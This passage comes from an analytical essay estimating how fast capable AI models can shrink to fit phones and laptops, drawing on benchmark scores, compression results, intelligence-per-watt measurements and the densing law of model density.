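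Expensive training therefore doesn't rule out capable AI on small devices, if the finished model fits on them and people can copy it. Hinton's mortal computers would prevent that copying. Companies already release small models that anyone can download, and these have been improving quickly. But expensive training does limit who can make the first copy. If it takes a data centre, the owners of data centres decide whether to release the model, though someone could still steal it.

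A downloaded model contains only what it learned in training, so a device that has to keep learning would need to use its own power to learn a new job. A human brain learns new jobs within its 20 watts. With digital copies, one machine could learn the job and send the changes to the rest.

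## What phones and laptops can run now

Engineers have spent several years fitting capable AI models onto small devices, so the case for capable small machines no longer rests on the brain alone. Phones and laptops already show that better algorithms keep reducing the hardware a given ability needs, although the best models that fit on them are still far behind those in data centres.

### Scores on each kind of device

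Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. In the version released in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. One coding test measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. About 60% of the index depends on questions or answers that AI companies can't see and so can't train their models on.

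Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's leading model the highest score, 65. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Both models run in data centres.

The best models that fit on a good laptop score 20. One is Inkling 2 Mini, which Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports is small enough for a MacBook. Another is Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. Both have open weights, so anyone can download them. They also fit on a gaming PC with an RTX 5090, a graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The PC runs them faster than a laptop does but doesn't make them more capable.

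Phones have less memory available for models. On a 12 GB iPhone, a model can use only about 6 GB, according to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026). MiniCPM5-15B, a Chinese model that scores 11, would need about 7.5 GB at four bits per parameter. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) also gives a score of 6 for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta had released for personal computers only four months earlier (Oberoi, *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC*, 2026).

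Three companies have put larger models on phones. PrismML compressed a 27-billion-parameter model to 3.9 GB. Edge0 (2026) reports that its 35-billion-parameter model generates 37 tokens a second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max. Apple ships a 20-billion-parameter model that stays in flash storage and loads only the parts it needs.

Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, measured Apple's model on a MacBook Pro. The model drew about 4 watts while generating text, which a phone can sustain, but it came last of four models on 20 maths problems. Apple tells developers in its guide not to use the model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning.

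A dash in the table means these makers and testers don't give the figure. The memory figures for the three models with scores of 11 and 20 assume four bits per parameter.

| Device | Model | Parameters (used per token) | Memory | Tokens a second | Power | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion (1 to 4 billion) | about 2 GB, on a Mac | – | about 4 watts, on a Mac | – |
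| Phone | 1-bit Bonsai 27B | 27 billion (all) | 3.9 GB | – | – | – |
| Phone | Edge0-35B | 35 billion (–) | 2.5 GB | 37 | – | – |
| Laptop | MiniCPM5-15B | 15 billion (2.8 billion) | about 7.5 GB | – | – | 11 |
| Laptop | Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion (5.4 billion) | about 13 GB | – | – | 20 |
| Laptop | Edge0-145B | 145 billion (10 billion) | 29 GB | 80 | about 120 watts | – |
| Gaming PC | Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion (all) | about 18 GB | – | up to 575 watts for the card | 20 |
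| Data centre | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 103 | – | 65 |

Edge0 claims that Edge0-145B is competitive with certain leading cloud models, but it chose the comparisons itself. It also says 40 GB of parameters are stored in system memory, which is hard to reconcile with peak memory use of 29 GB unless the two figures describe different machines. Even by the company's numbers, the laptop draws six times as much power as a brain.

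At four bits per parameter, Inkling 2 Mini reads about 2.7 GB for each token. If this takes 20 picojoules per bit, the high end of the published estimates, each token uses roughly 0.43 joules, and the brain's 20 watts would allow at most 46 tokens a second. The model generates about 152,000 tokens for an average task on the index, so one task would take at least 55 minutes. A laptop limited to 20 watts can probably run a model that scores 20, but not quickly. Rounding the parameters to four bits might also lower its score.

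### What compression costs

In distillation, engineers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model learns from the large one's answers, or from the probability the large one gives to every possible next word. These probabilities contain more information than the correct word alone, since they also show which other words would have been nearly as good. Apple distilled its models from Google's Gemini models, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. The small model usually ends up less capable than the large one and can pick up its mistakes.

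Engineers can also store each parameter with fewer bits. PrismML made two compressed versions of an Alibaba model that takes up 54 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter. In the smaller version, every parameter is −1 or +1, and each group of parameters shares a scaling factor, which brings the average to 1.125 bits per parameter. The other version also allows 0 and takes up 5.9 GB. PrismML tested all three models on 15 benchmarks.

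| Ability | Original, 54 GB | Three values, 5.9 GB | Two values, 3.9 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Using tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |

The phone version loses 14 points on tool use compared with the original, which raises the failure rate from 20% to 34%. PrismML's claim that tool use stays within a few points of the original is roughly true only of the laptop version. The smallest loss is in maths, where the original's score was close to perfect.

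Apple seems to have used milder compression. Simon found that the file in flash is 4.95 GB, or about two bits per parameter. Apple also applies the rounding during training, so the model learns to compensate for it.

A third technique is to use only part of the model for each token, as mixture-of-experts models do. Flash is too slow to supply different experts for every token, so Apple's model selects a set for each prompt and keeps it for a while. Simon's measurements suggest that it selects again about every 32 tokens. Together with its safety models, it took up 2 GiB of memory, compared with about 15 GiB for an open model of the same class. It used about a third as much energy on the maths problems as the most efficient open model Simon ran.

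*Paging the Experts* (2026) describes an independent test of a similar idea, in which an iPhone generated text from a model stored in flash. The test shows that the method works, but the researchers did not establish that it is worth using, because they did not score the quality of the text or compare it with text from smaller models that fit in memory.

Small models can also make up for their size by reasoning for longer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites a model with one billion parameters that beat one with eight billion by searching through many possible answers. In a variation on this, Inkling 2 Mini runs half of its 24 layers three times for every token, which adds computation without using more memory.

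Longer reasoning uses more time and energy for each answer. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that a larger model from the same company scores 31, up from 13 for its predecessor, but writes about 150,000 tokens per task instead of 37,000. Inkling 2 Mini's long answers also make it poor value on rented servers, where it costs $0.59 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores 28 for $0.15.

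### Accuracy per watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, asked how much of the work people give chatbots could move to small machines. They collected about a million questions. Half were real messages to ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning problems, with smaller sets of difficult exam questions. They gave these one at a time to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token, and recorded accuracy and power use.

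Most of the problems had known answers. For the chat messages, another language model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and a tie counted as a success.

Intelligence per watt is the average accuracy divided by the average power. The last column below reverses that division to recover the power.

| Year | Best local model and chip | Questions handled | Accuracy per watt | Power |
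|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.0008 | about 290 watts |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.0018 | about 270 watts |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.0042 | about 170 watts |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. The first factor is the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%, so better models can add at most another factor of 1.4 on these questions, at which point every answer would be right. The second is the fall in power to 170 watts, which is still more than eight times what a brain uses.

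The measure also favors low power so heavily that it is a poor indicator of how intelligent a system is. A 4-watt phone that answered only one question in five would score about 12 times as high as the M4 Max.

In the study's best-known result, local models handled 88.7% of the questions. A question counted as handled if at least one of the 20 or more models got it right, but a real user wouldn't know in advance which model to ask. The best single model handled 89% of the chat messages but only 65% of the reasoning problems and 52% of the graduate-level exam questions. Progress since 2023 was slowest on the hardest reasoning problems.

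### How fast the required size falls

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability developers get from each parameter. They estimated how many parameters a model from a reference series would need to match a given model's test scores, and divided this by the number the model really has. A model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density ρ grew with time *t* as

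ln ρ = At + B,

with *A* at about 0.007 per day. Density therefore doubles every ln 2 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months, and the size needed for a given score falls by half. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2025 version of the law with a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

Xiao and colleagues note that the rate depends on which benchmarks and reference models they use. Some of the researchers work for ModelBest, which co-founded the lab that makes MiniCPM5, so they have a commercial interest in small models.

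A doubling time of 3.3 months means that the necessary model size falls about 12-fold a year. Other evidence suggests a slower rate. In a talk on AI Engineer's site (2026), Ahmad Osman, who runs models on gaming cards, says that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters now beats the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, which came out about 18 months earlier. That is a 15-fold reduction in size, or about 6-fold a year, which means halving every 4.6 months. Osman also predicts that by late 2027 a model running on a single 32 GB card will match GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models of 2026.

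*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Cheaper chips and competition between companies account for some of this. Price is only an indirect measure of model size, but if models were shrinking 12-fold a year, prices would probably fall faster.

Epoch AI estimates that the best models that fit on one top gaming graphics card match the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The delay was 7 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that the real delay may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

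Epoch AI's 2026 update covers open models of any size, including those that need a data centre, and finds that since January they have been four months behind the leading closed models on average. The leading models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index since late 2024. At that rate, models that run on a gaming card and stay 6 to 12 months behind would stay about 7 to 14 points behind, however capable they became. That gap would help a defender with a data centre, but it would not help against harms that depend only on a system's absolute ability.

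### What the scores leave out

Some of the tests behind these trends no longer distinguish well between the leading models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September because the leading models had little room left to improve on it. When the company moved to harder and mostly private tests a month later, the gap between the best closed and the best open models grew from 3 points to 12. Part of the increase may be because harder tests spread strong models further apart, but it also suggests that the older tests made the open models look better than they were.

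Factual knowledge has not followed the densing law at all. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested models of many sizes on 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. A typical question asks when a particular university was founded. Someone who can narrow the answer to a 500-year range still needs about nine more bits of information to give the exact year, and reasoning cannot supply them.

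Across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models showed no measurable gain in factual knowledge for their size. The estimated improvement was a tenth of what the densing law predicts and could not be distinguished from zero. Total size also predicted a model's factual knowledge better than the number of parameters used per token, so activating only a few experts doesn't reduce the storage that facts require.

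A machine that can look things up may not need to store many facts. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopaedic knowledge to keep as much of its ability as possible. Such a model has to identify questions it can't answer from memory, and models are getting better at this. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, Inkling 2 Small answered 34% of the questions correctly, barely more than its predecessor's 32%. But it attempted only 53% of the questions, compared with its predecessor's 77%, and its rate of invented answers was 27%, down from 61%.

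It is less clear how much knowledge the core would need. An expert who consults a reference book already knows enough to choose the right book and judge whether the answer makes sense. Nobody has shown how much of the common sense that STRIPS lacked fits into a few billion parameters.

Long tasks are a harder test than single questions because small differences in reliability compound. If every step has to succeed and the model can't correct its mistakes, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 97% right finishes it 5% of the time. Real models can often notice an error and try again, so the difference is usually smaller. Even so, the points that the phone version of Bonsai lost on tool use matter more for an AI that works alone than for a chatbot.

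### Seven halvings

Mistral Large 4, a strong open model of 2026, has about a trillion parameters (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). At four bits each, they take up 500 GB. Seven halvings would reduce the model to 7.8 billion parameters and 3.9 GB, which fits into the 6 GB that an iPhone allows and leaves some room for the record of a conversation. These halvings would take 23 months at the densing law's rate, until about September 2028, or until the middle of 2029 at the rate in Osman's example.

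A 32 GB laptop needs only five halvings, which could happen during 2028. Storing each parameter in PrismML's 1.125 bits would reduce the number of halvings a phone needs from seven to five, but the model would lose some ability.

Several things could stop the trend first. If a parameter can hold about two bits of factual knowledge, a trillion parameters can hold 250 GB. A 3.9 GB file can hold at most a sixty-fourth of that, whatever the method. Flash storage could hold the rest, but that would nearly fill a 256 GB phone. Rounding and shrinking use up the same spare capacity, so a model that already packs more into each parameter will probably lose more when engineers round it.

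Time is another limit. Some recent small models have improved by reasoning for longer, and halving the size of a model doesn't shorten its answers. MiniCPM5 writes 84,000 tokens for an average task on the index, which would take 38 minutes at the 37 tokens a second that Edge0 reports for its own phone model. Few phones can run at full power for that long without overheating.

Progress in small models also depends on large ones. Apple needed Gemini as a teacher model, and PrismML needed a finished model from Alibaba. If companies stopped building larger models, engineers could keep compressing the existing ones, but they would eventually have no better models to train small ones from. Governments that controlled the data centres could therefore slow the improvement of small models, though they couldn't recall those already downloaded.

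Shrinking a model also can't give it abilities that the original lacks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Mistral Large 4 is weaker than both models in the title. Seven halvings would put a very useful assistant on a phone, but a human-level one would first have to exist in a data centre, and it might have far more than a trillion parameters.

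These trends show that developers can reduce the model size needed for a given test score about 6-fold in a year without a new theory of intelligence. They are not evidence for or against Byrnes's forecast, which assumes a method that nobody has invented yet.
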